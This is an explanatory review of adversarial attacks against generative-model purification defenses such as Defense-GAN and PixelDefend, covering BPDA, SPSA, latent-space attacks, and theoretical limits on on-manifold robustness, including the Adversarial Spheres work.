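Implicit differentiation does not require storing the steps of the search, but Chen and colleagues decided against it because the attacker would have to invert a matrix of second derivatives at every update. The method also assumes that the search has reached a minimum. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) tested it on classifiers that first fit a small set of parameters to each image by optimisation. Memory use stayed constant however many steps the optimisation took, but the attack was weaker than one using unrolling because the optimisation stops before reaching a minimum.

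Defense-GAN also stops its search early, so it only partly reproduces some changes along the generator's range, whereas P reproduces them in full. An attacker who relied on P would use too much of the budget on changes that the defense mostly removes.

### What the identity gets right and wrong

The derivative P helps to explain when BPDA should work. The following argument does not come from any of the papers. In the earlier calculation with a linear score w·x, an attacker who knows P does best by moving along Pw. BPDA moves along w instead, so a step of length 1 changes the projected score by:

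w·Pw/‖w‖ = ‖Pw‖²/‖w‖

This is never negative, so a small BPDA step never moves the score in the wrong direction, and it makes progress unless Pw is zero. But the score changes at only ‖Pw‖/‖w‖ of the best possible rate.

The guarantee holds only for L2 steps. Under an L-infinity budget, attacks usually move along the sign of w, which can lower the projected score. For example, take w = (3, 1) and a manifold along (1, −2). Then Pw is (0.2, −0.4), and a step along (1, 1) lowers the projected score by 0.2 per unit.

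In this linear model, BPDA moves in the same direction as an oblivious attack, so its advantage must come from the forward pass. The classifier's gradient depends on the input, and BPDA computes it at the purified image, which is what the classifier receives. BPDA also continues until the defended classifier gives a wrong answer, whereas an oblivious attack stops once the undefended classifier does.

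Chen and colleagues measured how much each attack had to change an image to succeed against Defense-GAN. Their classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s in images with pixel values from −1 to 1.

| Latent numbers | BPDA, average L2 distance | Chen's attack, average L2 distance | Chen's distance ÷ BPDA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 5.76 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 9.24 | 5.64 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 7.13 | 5.57 | 0.78 |

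If Chen's attack were the best possible and the linear model were exact, the last column would equal ‖Pw‖/‖w‖. The column rises with more latent numbers, as expected, because a larger tangent space contains more of w. Its values are also far higher than weights in a random direction would give (about 0.09 with 8 latent numbers and 0.18 with 32), probably because a trained classifier responds mostly to changes along the manifold. Some of the difference between the attacks may instead arise because Chen's attack also tries a second starting image and keeps the better result.

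Chen instead attributes BPDA's weakness to its assumption that the adversarial image lies near the generator's range, which is less likely with a small generator. Under either explanation, BPDA should do better with more latent dimensions. But the calculation above shows that the identity is a poor substitute for the projection's derivative even when the image is exactly on the range.

### The break of PixelDefend

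BPDA is well suited to attacking PixelDefend, because PixelDefend can change each value by at most 16 levels, which keeps g(x) close to x. Where the most probable value lies outside that limit, the purified value is normally the input plus or minus 16, so it changes by the same amount as the input, as in the identity approximation.

Athalye and colleagues ran the attack on the whole CIFAR-10 test set with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8 pixel levels. They used PixelCNN++ instead of the original PixelCNN because a trained copy was available, and converted its output to probabilities for the 256 pixel values. Their classifier scored 95% on clean images. The attack reduced the defended system's accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% Song had reported for an ordinary ResNet.

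Song's best results came from combining PixelDefend with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues tried this with a classifier trained on PGD examples, which scored 47% under attack on its own. Adding PixelDefend did not make it more robust. They did not report results for Song's own combination, which used FGSM training and had scored 70%.

Uesato and colleagues broke PixelDefend independently with SPSA, which needs no derivatives. The attacker adds a random pattern v of +1s and −1s to the image, scaled by a small δ, then subtracts it instead, and compares the loss F of the whole system in the two cases:

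gradient estimate = average over v of v · (F(x + δv) − F(x − δv)) / (2δ)

If F is smooth, this average approaches the true gradient, including the purifier's effect, as δ shrinks. It also works when the exact derivative is zero, as long as the output changes over a distance of δ. Each random pattern requires two runs of the purifier. At a budget of 8, SPSA reduced accuracy from 75% to 10%.

Neither team attacked Song's exact system. Uesato and colleagues replaced the greedy procedure with gradient-based purification, and their version kept 75% accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, more than Song's did. Still, two different attacks on two different copies left almost the same accuracy, so a flaw in one copy is unlikely to explain the break.

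### Song's three arguments

Song and colleagues had expected adversarial examples for the whole system to be hard to find, first because gradients vanish in the unrolled purifier. BPDA and SPSA avoid this problem because they don't use those gradients. In the failed test, BIM returned the original images unchanged. BIM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by a full level however small the gradient is, so the computed gradient must have been exactly zero. This can easily happen in such a long chain. If each of 3,072 steps multiplied the gradient by 0.9, for instance, the result would be around 10⁻¹⁴¹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

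BPDA is also much faster than Song's attack. At PixelDefend's normal speed, purification over 100 BPDA steps would take about 28 seconds per image, instead of six minutes.

The second argument was that the PixelCNN's likelihood is too rugged for gradient methods to increase. Uesato and colleagues found that gradient methods can increase it if the model describes each pixel's distribution with smooth curves instead of 256 separate probabilities. The difficulty therefore came at least partly from how Song's model represented pixel values.

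The argument from separate training said that one perturbation would rarely fool both the classifier and the density model. Uesato and colleagues tested this on the detector, which rejects images of low probability. They added the negative log-likelihood to the attack's objective, with a weight λ, and ran PGD on the sum:

minimise (true class's logit − largest other logit) − λ · log p(x′)

With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, the detector had caught 99.7% of oblivious PGD examples. It caught none of the new examples, which were more probable under the density model than the natural images they came from. A single perturbation could fool both the classifier and the density model, even though they had been trained separately.

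### Signs of an unreliable test

Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of obfuscated gradients that a reader can look for in published results. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had shown several of them:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. With FGSM training and PixelDefend, Song's ResNet did slightly worse under FGSM than under BIM, although BIM is the stronger attack on the undefended network.
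- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, as in the Defense-GAN tests.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could simply submit a clean image of another class. The Carlini-Wagner attack on Defense-GAN had no fixed budget, but accuracy on MNIST stayed above 91%.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
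- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker. PixelDefend's accuracy with an ordinary ResNet was 78% under Carlini-Wagner at budgets of 2, 8 and 16. This attack looks for the smallest change that fools the undefended classifier, so it made little use of the extra room.

A test can show none of these symptoms and still be too weak, so it also matters how the attack computes its gradient and whether it averages over the purifier's randomness. Even a standard set of attacks can be too weak. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack, a widely used collection, succeeded less often against diffusion purifiers than PGD with EOT. The paper computed gradients through a shortened version of the purification process.

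The way a paper combines attack results can also hide a defense's failures. Song and colleagues reported the lowest average accuracy under any one attack, which was 46% for the ordinary ResNet under both FGSM and BIM. Athalye and colleagues recommend choosing the best attack separately for each image. FGSM and BIM each fooled the system on 54% of the images. If BIM fooled it on every image where FGSM failed, an attacker who could choose between them could have fooled it on all the images.

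## What happens when the attack is built inside the generator's range?

If an attacker submits an image that Defense-GAN's generator can produce, a perfect projection returns it unchanged, because the closest generated image is the image itself. The attacker doesn't need a gradient through the projection and only has to find an image in the generator's range that looks like the original and that the classifier mislabels. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that such images exist for MNIST, but Defense-GAN's imprecise search often failed to preserve them. Later attacks accounted for this imprecision and broke the defense almost completely.

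### Adversarial images that a perfect projection keeps

Let g be a perfect projection onto the range of the generator G, and f the classifier. For every latent code z:

g(G(z)) = G(z), so f(g(G(z))) = f(G(z))

Athalye and colleagues call the resulting attack reparameterization. The attacker searches over latent codes instead of pixels and differentiates through the generator once per step, so the gradient never passes through the defense's long search loop, where it could vanish or explode.

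For each test image x, they solved a version of the Carlini-Wagner problem restricted to the generator range:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The penalty ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. The attack started from the code whose output was closest to x and ran for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image. The generator was a Wasserstein GAN, and the classifier was 99.3% accurate on clean digits.

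The attack succeeded on every image. The average L2 distance from the original image was about 2.1 inside the generator's range, which is 1.46 times the average of 1.45 for the undefended classifier. A Defense-GAN with a perfect projection would therefore have 0% accuracy against changes of this size. Some of the extra distance probably comes from reconstruction error, because the generator cannot reproduce the original image exactly even before the attack begins.

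### What the real search does to these images

The same attack failed against the real Defense-GAN. Athalye and colleagues explain that Defense-GAN's search moves the image "off the projection". Since the output cannot leave the generator's range, this must mean that the search moves the image to a different point in that range.

This can happen because the search starts from random codes, without access to the attacker's z. It may stop at another local minimum, or before it has reproduced every detail. The attack also minimises distance, so the attacked image usually lies just across the decision boundary. A small reconstruction error can then move it back to the correct side.

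Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real search with BPDA and a penalty on L2 distance. This reduced accuracy to 55%, with a maximum normalised distance of 0.0051 for successful attacks. Their figures show that they normalised by dividing the L2 distance by the 784 pixels, since they give the undefended distance as both 1.45 and 0.0019, and 1.45 divided by 784 is 0.00185. The maximum of 0.0051 is therefore an L2 distance of about 4.0, enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white.

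Defense-GAN was harder to attack because its search for a projection was inaccurate. A version that projected perfectly would have failed on every image at an average distance of 2.1, while the real one still classified more than half of them correctly at distances of up to 4.0. A defender could not simply make the search worse, because a poor search also causes the classifier to mislabel clean digits.

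Athalye and colleagues also say that the original white-box tests of Defense-GAN unrolled the search, and take the poor results as a sign that unrolling breaks the gradient. If those tests left out the search instead, as the later Inv-GAN code suggests they may have, their results are not evidence about unrolling. In the slides for their 2018 conference talk, Athalye and colleagues listed Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge for others because they had broken it "only partially".

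### Searching for pairs of latent codes

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, who had independently developed nearly the same defense, answered that challenge. In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), they call their version Invert and Classify. It searches for the generated image closest to the input, as Defense-GAN does, but rejects the input if the distance between the two is η or more. They first proposed it as a defense in its own right, but their 2019 revision presents it only as a step towards their attack.

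Their early attempts to attack it from the pixels had failed. They couldn't get an attack to work by unrolling the search, which typically took more than 2,000 steps. They also trained an encoder network to imitate the search and attacked that. The resulting images easily fooled the encoder and classifier together but seldom fooled the real system.

They then searched over pairs of latent codes. Suppose an attacker changes a real image x into x′, moving it by at most ε. If the defense accepts both images and replaces them with G(z) and G(z′), the triangle inequality gives:

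‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε

Every successful attack therefore leaves behind two generated images that are at most 2η + ε apart and that the classifier labels differently. The pair search looks for the worst such case, where L measures the disagreement between the classifier's outputs:

maximise L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) over z and z′, subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

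Jalal and colleagues call this the "overpowered attack" because the attacker chooses both images and decides where the defender's search ends. If even this attacker can't cause much disagreement, Invert and Classify is safe, however poor its search is. But a successful attack doesn't prove the defense unsafe, because the attack may find a pair of images that has no real image near it, or one that the defender's search would never return.

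The bound also becomes loose when the generator is poor. If η = 2 and ε = 1.5, to use invented values, the two images may be 5.5 apart, more than three times the attacker's budget. Images that far apart may really show different digits.

Jalal and colleagues tried the pair search on a classifier that predicts gender from CelebA photographs. They aimed for an average squared difference of 0.0002 per colour value between the two images and accepted pairs up to 0.0005. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs were within this limit, and the classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of those. Many of the pairs had features of both classes and differed slightly in facial hair or eye shape, so some of the different labels may have been reasonable.

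The complete defense gave both images in every pair the same answer, which Jalal and colleagues also attribute to imperfect projection. Athalye and colleagues had found the same accidental protection on MNIST. Jalal and colleagues nevertheless claim that the pair search reduces Invert and Classify to 0% accuracy, which can be true only if the projection preserves the images.

### The attack on a given test image

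A fair test of Defense-GAN has to start from a real test image, so the attacker cannot choose both members of the pair. Jalal and colleagues fix x, whose true class is y, and search for a single code z. As before, Z(·, y) is the logit of the true class and M(·) the largest logit among the others:

maximise the average over τ of M(u) − Z(u, y), where u = G(z) + στ/‖τ‖₂

subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

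The vector τ is random Gaussian noise. Dividing it by its own length and multiplying by σ gives a random change of length σ. This change simulates the error in the defender's search, which may return a code close to z instead of z itself. Averaging over the noise, a form of EOT, favours images that the classifier still gets wrong when the code shifts slightly.

The attack goes as follows:

1. Find the code whose output is closest to x, and start from there.
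2. Generate G(z), add 100 random noise vectors to it separately, and compute how far the wrong class leads on average.
3. Move z in the direction that increases this lead, minus a penalty for exceeding the distance limit.
4. Adjust the weight λ of the penalty, and repeat.
5. Run the whole search several times and submit the image with the largest average lead.

The penalty comes from adding this term to the objective:

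λ · (0.0051 − ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784)

While the image is too far from x, the bracket is negative and each update increases λ, so the next steps pull the image back toward x. Once the image is within the limit, λ falls and the next steps can put more weight on fooling the classifier.

The limit applies to the L2 distance itself, not its square. The 2 next to the norm is a subscript, and the paper's pseudocode omits it. The budget is therefore a total L2 distance of about 4.0, which agrees with Athalye's conversion. If the distance were squared, the budget would be only 2.0. Jalal and colleagues describe 0.0051 as the average distance in the earlier attack, while Athalye and colleagues call it the maximum. Since Jalal and colleagues used it as a maximum, their attack was allowed no larger a distance than the earlier one under either description.

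| Attack on MNIST | Projection | L2 distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye, search in the generator range | Perfect (assumed) | 2.1 on average | 0% |
| Athalye, BPDA | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | at most 4.0 | 55% |
| Jalal, latent search with noise | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | at most 4.0 | 3% |
| Jalal, latent search with noise | 200 steps, 10 starts | at most 4.0 | 5% |

With σ = 0.5, the attack fooled Defense-GAN on 97% of the 10,000 test images. At least 52 of the 55 points of accuracy that remained under BPDA were therefore obscurity in Uesato's sense, meaning that adversarial examples existed but BPDA had failed to find them.

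The 5% figure is for the settings that Samangouei and colleagues recommended. With only 200 steps, repeated runs of the search can return quite different reconstructions of the same image. Jalal and colleagues therefore tried six noise levels for each image, from σ = 1 to σ = 3.5. Since the defense is random, some of the attack's successes may have been luck. Six independent attempts with a 40% chance each would fool the defense on 95% of images, and the paper doesn't mention retesting the successful images on a new run. An attacker who can submit several images would still benefit from such luck.

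Besides averaging over noise, Jalal's attack has a different goal from Athalye's search in the generator range. Athalye's search looked for the smallest change that worked, whereas Jalal's keeps increasing the wrong class's lead as far as the distance limit allows. This second difference alone would leave more room for error in the projection. Jalal's paper doesn't test the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much the noise averaging contributed.

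The attack also depends on a good generator. Every submitted image is generated and lies within 4.0 of the original, so the generator must have been able to come that close to at least 97% of the test digits. A much worse generator would have prevented this attack, but it would also have damaged clean images.

A budget of 4.0 is nearly three times the average distance needed to fool the undefended classifier. But it is less than half the 8.4 that FGSM could use at ε = 0.3, where Defense-GAN originally scored around 90% on MNIST. The result refutes the original claim of robustness, but it doesn't show how Defense-GAN performs against much smaller changes.

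### Attacking other defenses that invert a generator

Jalal's attack only considers images that the generator can produce. Chen and colleagues wanted one that could use any image and would work on any defense that inverts a generative model. They minimise:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ · max(h(x′, y) − h(x′, t), 0)

Here h is the score that the complete defense gives to the true class y or a wrong class t. The attack runs twice, once from the original image and once from an adversarial image in the generator's range, and keeps the result with the smaller distortion. The search for the second starting image is almost the same as in Athalye's reparameterization, but the image can then leave the range.

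To compute the gradient, they differentiate through only the last five steps of the defender's search. They prove that this approximates the first terms of an infinite series for the exact derivative, assuming that the search has found the optimal code, that the steps are small enough for the curvature there, and that the five steps stay close to that code.

Their other main target was Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which has no separate classifier. ABS trains a variational autoencoder for each class, which is an autoencoder trained so that random latent codes also decode to plausible images. To classify an input, ABS searches for each autoencoder's best reconstruction of it and chooses a class based mainly on which reconstruction fits best.

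Chen and colleagues tested their attack on two-class problems: telling 3s from 5s on MNIST and planes from horses on CIFAR-10. The main comparisons used 100 images. On both datasets, the attack reduced the accuracy of ABS and Defense-GAN more than BPDA did at the same distance. Its average distance was up to 50% smaller than BPDA's against Defense-GAN, and 21% to 27% smaller against ABS on MNIST, depending on the number of latent dimensions. Every attack had 75 updates, which may have been too few for BPDA because its gradients are approximate.

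They also compared the computation needed for each update of the image. NES, like SPSA, is an attack that estimates gradients from random changes to the input.

| Attack | Searches per update | Steps per search, Defense-GAN | Steps per search, ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1 | 150 | 200 |
| BPDA | 1 | 300 | 350 |
| NES | 50 | 300 | 350 |

By this count, Chen's attack needs half as much computation as BPDA against Defense-GAN and a hundredth as much as NES. It needs less than BPDA because an encoder gives each search a good starting code, but BPDA could use the same encoder. The count leaves out the computation needed to train the encoder.

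The encoder only supplies the starting point. Chen and colleagues warn that using its output in place of the search result would give inaccurate gradients and could make the attack fail. Jalal's early experiment, which replaced the search with an encoder, had produced that kind of failure.

Chen and colleagues found that many of the digits Defense-GAN produced from their adversarial images were ambiguous and belonged to no class. They conclude that the latent space has "holes", codes for which the generator produces images unlike any in the training set. An image in the generator's range may therefore lie off the data manifold, and a classifier has not been trained on shapes between a 3 and a 5.

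One attempt to keep the search out of the holes added a penalty to Defense-GAN for codes that look unlike random draws from the training distribution, but the generator still produced images off the manifold. In ABS, penalising codes that were rare among the training images gave no significant gain in robustness.

ABS was also easier to fool with more latent dimensions. With 8 dimensions, the autoencoder trained on one digit could not reproduce the other digit well, but with 32 it often could, so comparing reconstructions was less informative. The average distance Chen's attack needed fell from 4.85 to 3.90, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1.

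Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that both defenses protect about as well as adversarial training. This is consistent with Jalal's 3%, because an adversarially trained classifier also loses accuracy as the budget grows. But an adversarially trained classifier needs no search to classify an image, so even with equal protection, Defense-GAN would require much more computation per image.

### Training a classifier on the pairs

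Jalal and colleagues also used the pair search to train a more robust classifier. For a classifier f with parameters θ, their Robust Manifold Defense is:

minimise over θ: μ · max L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · average of L(y, f(x))

The maximum is over pairs at most 2η + 2ε apart, and μ balances it against ordinary training on labelled images. The limit is ε larger than before because nothing now rejects attacked images, so an image that starts within η of the generator's range can be as far as η + ε from it after the attack.

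They expected this to have two advantages over ordinary adversarial training. The latent space has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space, which makes the worst case easier to find. The pairs can also come from anywhere in the generator's range instead of only from near the training images.

Jalal and colleagues argue, using the triangle inequality, that if the generator approximates the data well, robustness inside its range implies robustness around real images. But the inequality only limits how far apart the images are. With Invert and Classify, the classifier receives only generated images, so the argument holds. Without a projection, the classifier also receives x′ itself, and its output may be quite different from its output on the nearby G(z′). Projection was originally proposed because classifiers can fail in this way just off the manifold.

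Their MNIST experiment combined the pairs with adversarial training. They started with a classifier trained on PGD examples at an L2 budget of 1.5. In each of about ten cycles, they used a variational autoencoder to find 50 pairs, took one small gradient step to reduce the classifier's disagreement on them, and ran five more epochs of PGD training. The table compares the result with the original classifier and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its altered copy. The attacker seems to have run PGD on each classifier with no projection in front of it.

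| Attack on MNIST test images | PGD training | TRADES | With latent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 budget 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| L2 budget 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| L2 budget 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| L2 budget 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs push the classifier out of a local minimum. Ordinary PGD training had reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images but levelled off at about 90% on the test images. But the pairs contributed only about ten gradient steps, which is very little for a gain of more than six points. Replacing those steps with small random changes to the parameters, then repeating the same extra training, would show whether the pairs themselves mattered.

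The results at the larger budget are even harder to believe. Raising the budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered accuracy by 14 and 22 points for the other two classifiers but by only about 1 point for this one, although its PGD training had also used 1.5. A larger budget that hardly helps the attacker is a symptom of obfuscated gradients. Going from 40 to 100 PGD steps doesn't rule this out, since both attacks follow the same gradients. Transfer and gradient-free attacks would be a better check, but the comparison includes neither.

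The method also needs a good generator, which Jalal and colleagues call its main limitation. A poor generator requires a large η, which forces the classifier to give the same answer for images that are far apart and may make it less robust on real images. Training on too many pairs can teach the classifier the generator's flaws, until it guesses at random on real images. On CelebA, training on pairs reduced the share of new pairs that received different answers from 57% to 22% and left clean accuracy at 97%. That test used the same generator and attack as the training, so it gives little evidence about attacks on real photographs.

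There is little independent evidence of the defense's robustness. Athalye and colleagues did not test the version with adversarial training. In an undated project report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Prakash, Fernandes and Lau attacked the Robust Manifold Defense with FGSM, iterative FGSM, single-pixel changes, a max-min search and a method based on the geometry of a variational autoencoder. They could not break it completely, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. It is unclear whether anyone has independently confirmed the 96.26%.

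## Why do adversarial inputs exist on the data manifold itself?

A generator can produce images unlike any real one, so attacks inside the range of Defense-GAN's generator do not show whether classifiers fail on the true data manifold. If classifiers do fail there, even a perfect generative model would leave some adversarial images unchanged. Researchers have found classifier errors in the ranges of several generators and on artificial manifolds that are known exactly. Ordinary attacks, which can change the pixels freely, mostly leave the manifold, but this does not show whether classifiers also fail on it.

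### Errors on a known manifold

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used artificial data to study errors on a manifold without having to learn the manifold. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, is better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each data point lies on one of two spheres centered on the origin of a 500-dimensional space, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. No point is ambiguous, and a perfect classifier only has to measure a point's distance from the origin.

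"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. The network made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. The paper then attacked it with PGD, but rescaled the point to its original radius after every step, so the point stayed on the data manifold and kept its true class.

The attack still found errors. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the spheres are 0.3 apart, and the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

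A simpler network shows how a classifier can be this accurate and still have errors so close by. After a rotation of the coordinates, it computes this score and chooses the outer sphere when the score is positive:

s(z) = Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² − 1

The network is perfect only if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, although 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. (A figure caption in the paper gives 394.)

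Suppose, with invented numbers, that 250 of the coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, so all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group of coordinates. The sum is then about 0.8, which is below 1, so the network is right. On the outer sphere the sum is about 1.35, and the network is right again. To cause an error on the inner sphere, an attacker has to put five sixths of the squared length into the first group. A random point has less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of meeting this condition, but an attacker can meet it by moving a typical point a distance of only 0.36.

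Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier using only 38% of the coordinates would misclassify about one point in 10¹⁴. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how to fool such a classifier without leaving the outer sphere. The attacker shrinks the coordinates the classifier uses until its answer changes, then enlarges the ignored coordinates to restore the point's original radius.

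More training does not necessarily help. Gilmer and colleagues also started the simple network with only correct coefficients and trained it on the same limited data. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. But with fresh data at every step, the network learned a perfect solution.

### How rare errors can be close to every point

Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any classifier for the spheres. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and d the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. In n dimensions, d is at most about:

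Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. Doubling this limit would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

The limit comes from the geometry of the sphere. Errors are furthest from the other points on average when they all lie in a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's area is close to its equator, so a cap that covers even 1% of the area has to extend nearly to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were close to the limit for all three.

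The theorem allows for classifiers that make no errors, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that produces a robust classifier for the spheres. The method links points that are only slightly more than √2 apart, so the inner sphere's points form one tightly connected group and the outer sphere's points remain isolated. Nearest-neighbour classification fails on the same task because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to the inner sphere's points than to one another.

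The limit also depends on how widely the data are spread. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result for classes that cover enough of a sphere, where nearly every point of a class lies close to its boundary. But a classifier can be quite robust when both classes occupy only small regions, as *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows with an example in 100 dimensions.

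Images may be closer to this second case. In the sphere experiments, the attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, and at 100 the average distance was still about 0.7. Pope and colleagues' estimate of 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST is far below this threshold, while the estimate of 97 from a diffusion model is just below it. The threshold may not apply to images, since the sphere networks were trained on far more data than MNIST contains.

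Gilmer and colleagues looked for a similar limit on MNIST and found that its geometry allows much more robustness. They made an artificial set of errors from all images beyond a threshold along the direction in which MNIST varies most. This set contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. A second artificial set, along a direction in which MNIST hardly varies, contained just 0.01% of the images, yet the average distance to it was only 0.084. A classifier's errors can therefore be very close to most images if they lie in directions where the data vary little.

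### A limit for generated images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a similar limit for images from a smooth generator. They assume that the latent code z is a standard Gaussian vector with d entries, and that small changes to the code cause only small changes to the image. In the simplest version, some constant L satisfies this inequality for every pair of codes:

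‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖₂

Let r be the distance from a generated image to the nearest other generated image that the classifier labels differently. If no class covers more than half of the images, the share of images with r ≤ η is at least:

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / (2L²))

For η = 2L, this is 83%. The codes are typically about √d long. If the images have the same typical length and L is 1, a change of 2L is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

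Like the theorem about spheres, this one follows from geometry. Most points in a high-dimensional Gaussian lie close to a boundary, no matter how a classifier divides it up. The result therefore also applies to a perfect classifier, whose answer changes only when the true class does. It shows that most images are close to a boundary, but not that the classifier makes mistakes there. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, a smooth generator with a very large latent space cannot be a good model of natural images.

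Generators with 100 latent variables were trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 to test how tight the limit is. The table gives the distance within which the classifier's answer changes for a quarter of the generated images, as a fraction of a typical image's norm. The theoretical limit applies to both measured columns.

| Dataset and classifier | Theoretical limit | Measured, within the generator range | Measured, any image |
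|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The theorem's limit on robustness is 11 to 21 times the measured distance within the generator range, but only about 2 to 6 times in latent space, where the smoothness assumption is unnecessary. Part of the larger gap therefore probably comes from a cautious estimate of smoothness. In both cases, real classifiers are much less robust than the theorem allows, so geometry alone does not explain their errors.

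Fawzi and colleagues also prove a result directly relevant to Defense-GAN. With a perfect projection in front of the classifier, the smallest change to a generated image that fools the system is between r/2 and r. The upper bound holds because the projection leaves generated images unchanged.

For the ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a perfect projection would therefore raise the distance in the last column from 0.020% to between 0.30% and 0.59%, an improvement of at least fifteenfold and more than adversarial training achieved. But the defended system would still be vulnerable to changes of less than 1% of an image's length, because changes that small within the generator's range can alter the classifier's answer.

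### Searching for on-manifold images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for on-manifold adversarial examples among pictures. They trained a separate generative model for each class of EMNIST (a larger collection of handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. Each model's encoder gives an image x of class y a latent code z of ten numbers, and dec is its decoder. The attack looks for a small change ζ to the code that increases the classifier's loss:

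maximise J(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

It succeeded on all three datasets, although such examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes looked like edits to the picture's content, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were usually larger than ordinary perturbations when measured in pixels.

Stutz and colleagues also made a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. A program makes each image by taking a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating it by random amounts. The program replaces the decoder, and its possible outputs are the manifold. The attack also worked on FONTS, so on-manifold errors in pictures are not just a product of badly trained generators.

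An attacker does not even need an existing image to start from. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated new images that people assign to one class y and the classifier to another class t. Three of the four researchers had also worked on PixelDefend. Their generator takes a class label as well as a latent code, and the attack minimises a sum of three terms:

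−log p_f(t | G(z, y)) + λ₁ · average of max(|zᵢ − z⁰ᵢ| − s, 0) − λ₂ · log p_c(y | G(z, y))

Here p_f is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to a class. The first term rewards images that this classifier assigns to t. The middle term keeps the code close to a random starting code z⁰, with a small allowance s, so that the search doesn't always end at the same image. The last term uses a second classifier, with probabilities p_c, to keep the image in class y.

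Song and colleagues had five people label each image and took the majority answer. The labelers could also say that an image belonged to no class. The majority answer was correct for 99.6% of real MNIST digits. An attack counted as successful only if people assigned the image to class y. The table gives the success rates against adversarially trained classifiers.

| Dataset | PGD, small perturbations | Generated images |
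|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because PGD could aim for any wrong class but had a small budget. Generated images also fooled two MNIST classifiers with certified defenses, which come with a proof that small changes to most images cannot alter the answer. No attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 could fool the better classifier on more than 5.8% of images, but 88.8% of the generated images fooled it. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only small changes to existing images.

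### Artefacts and changed classes

An image from a generator may be an artefact that lies off the true manifold. Its true class may also have changed, so that the classifier's new answer is correct. Stutz and colleagues exclude changed classes by requiring that an on-manifold adversarial example still be more likely to belong to its original class than to any other under the true data distribution. Nobody knows that distribution for real pictures, so they use a separate decoder for each class. This works only if a decoder trained on 4s, for example, never produces a 9.

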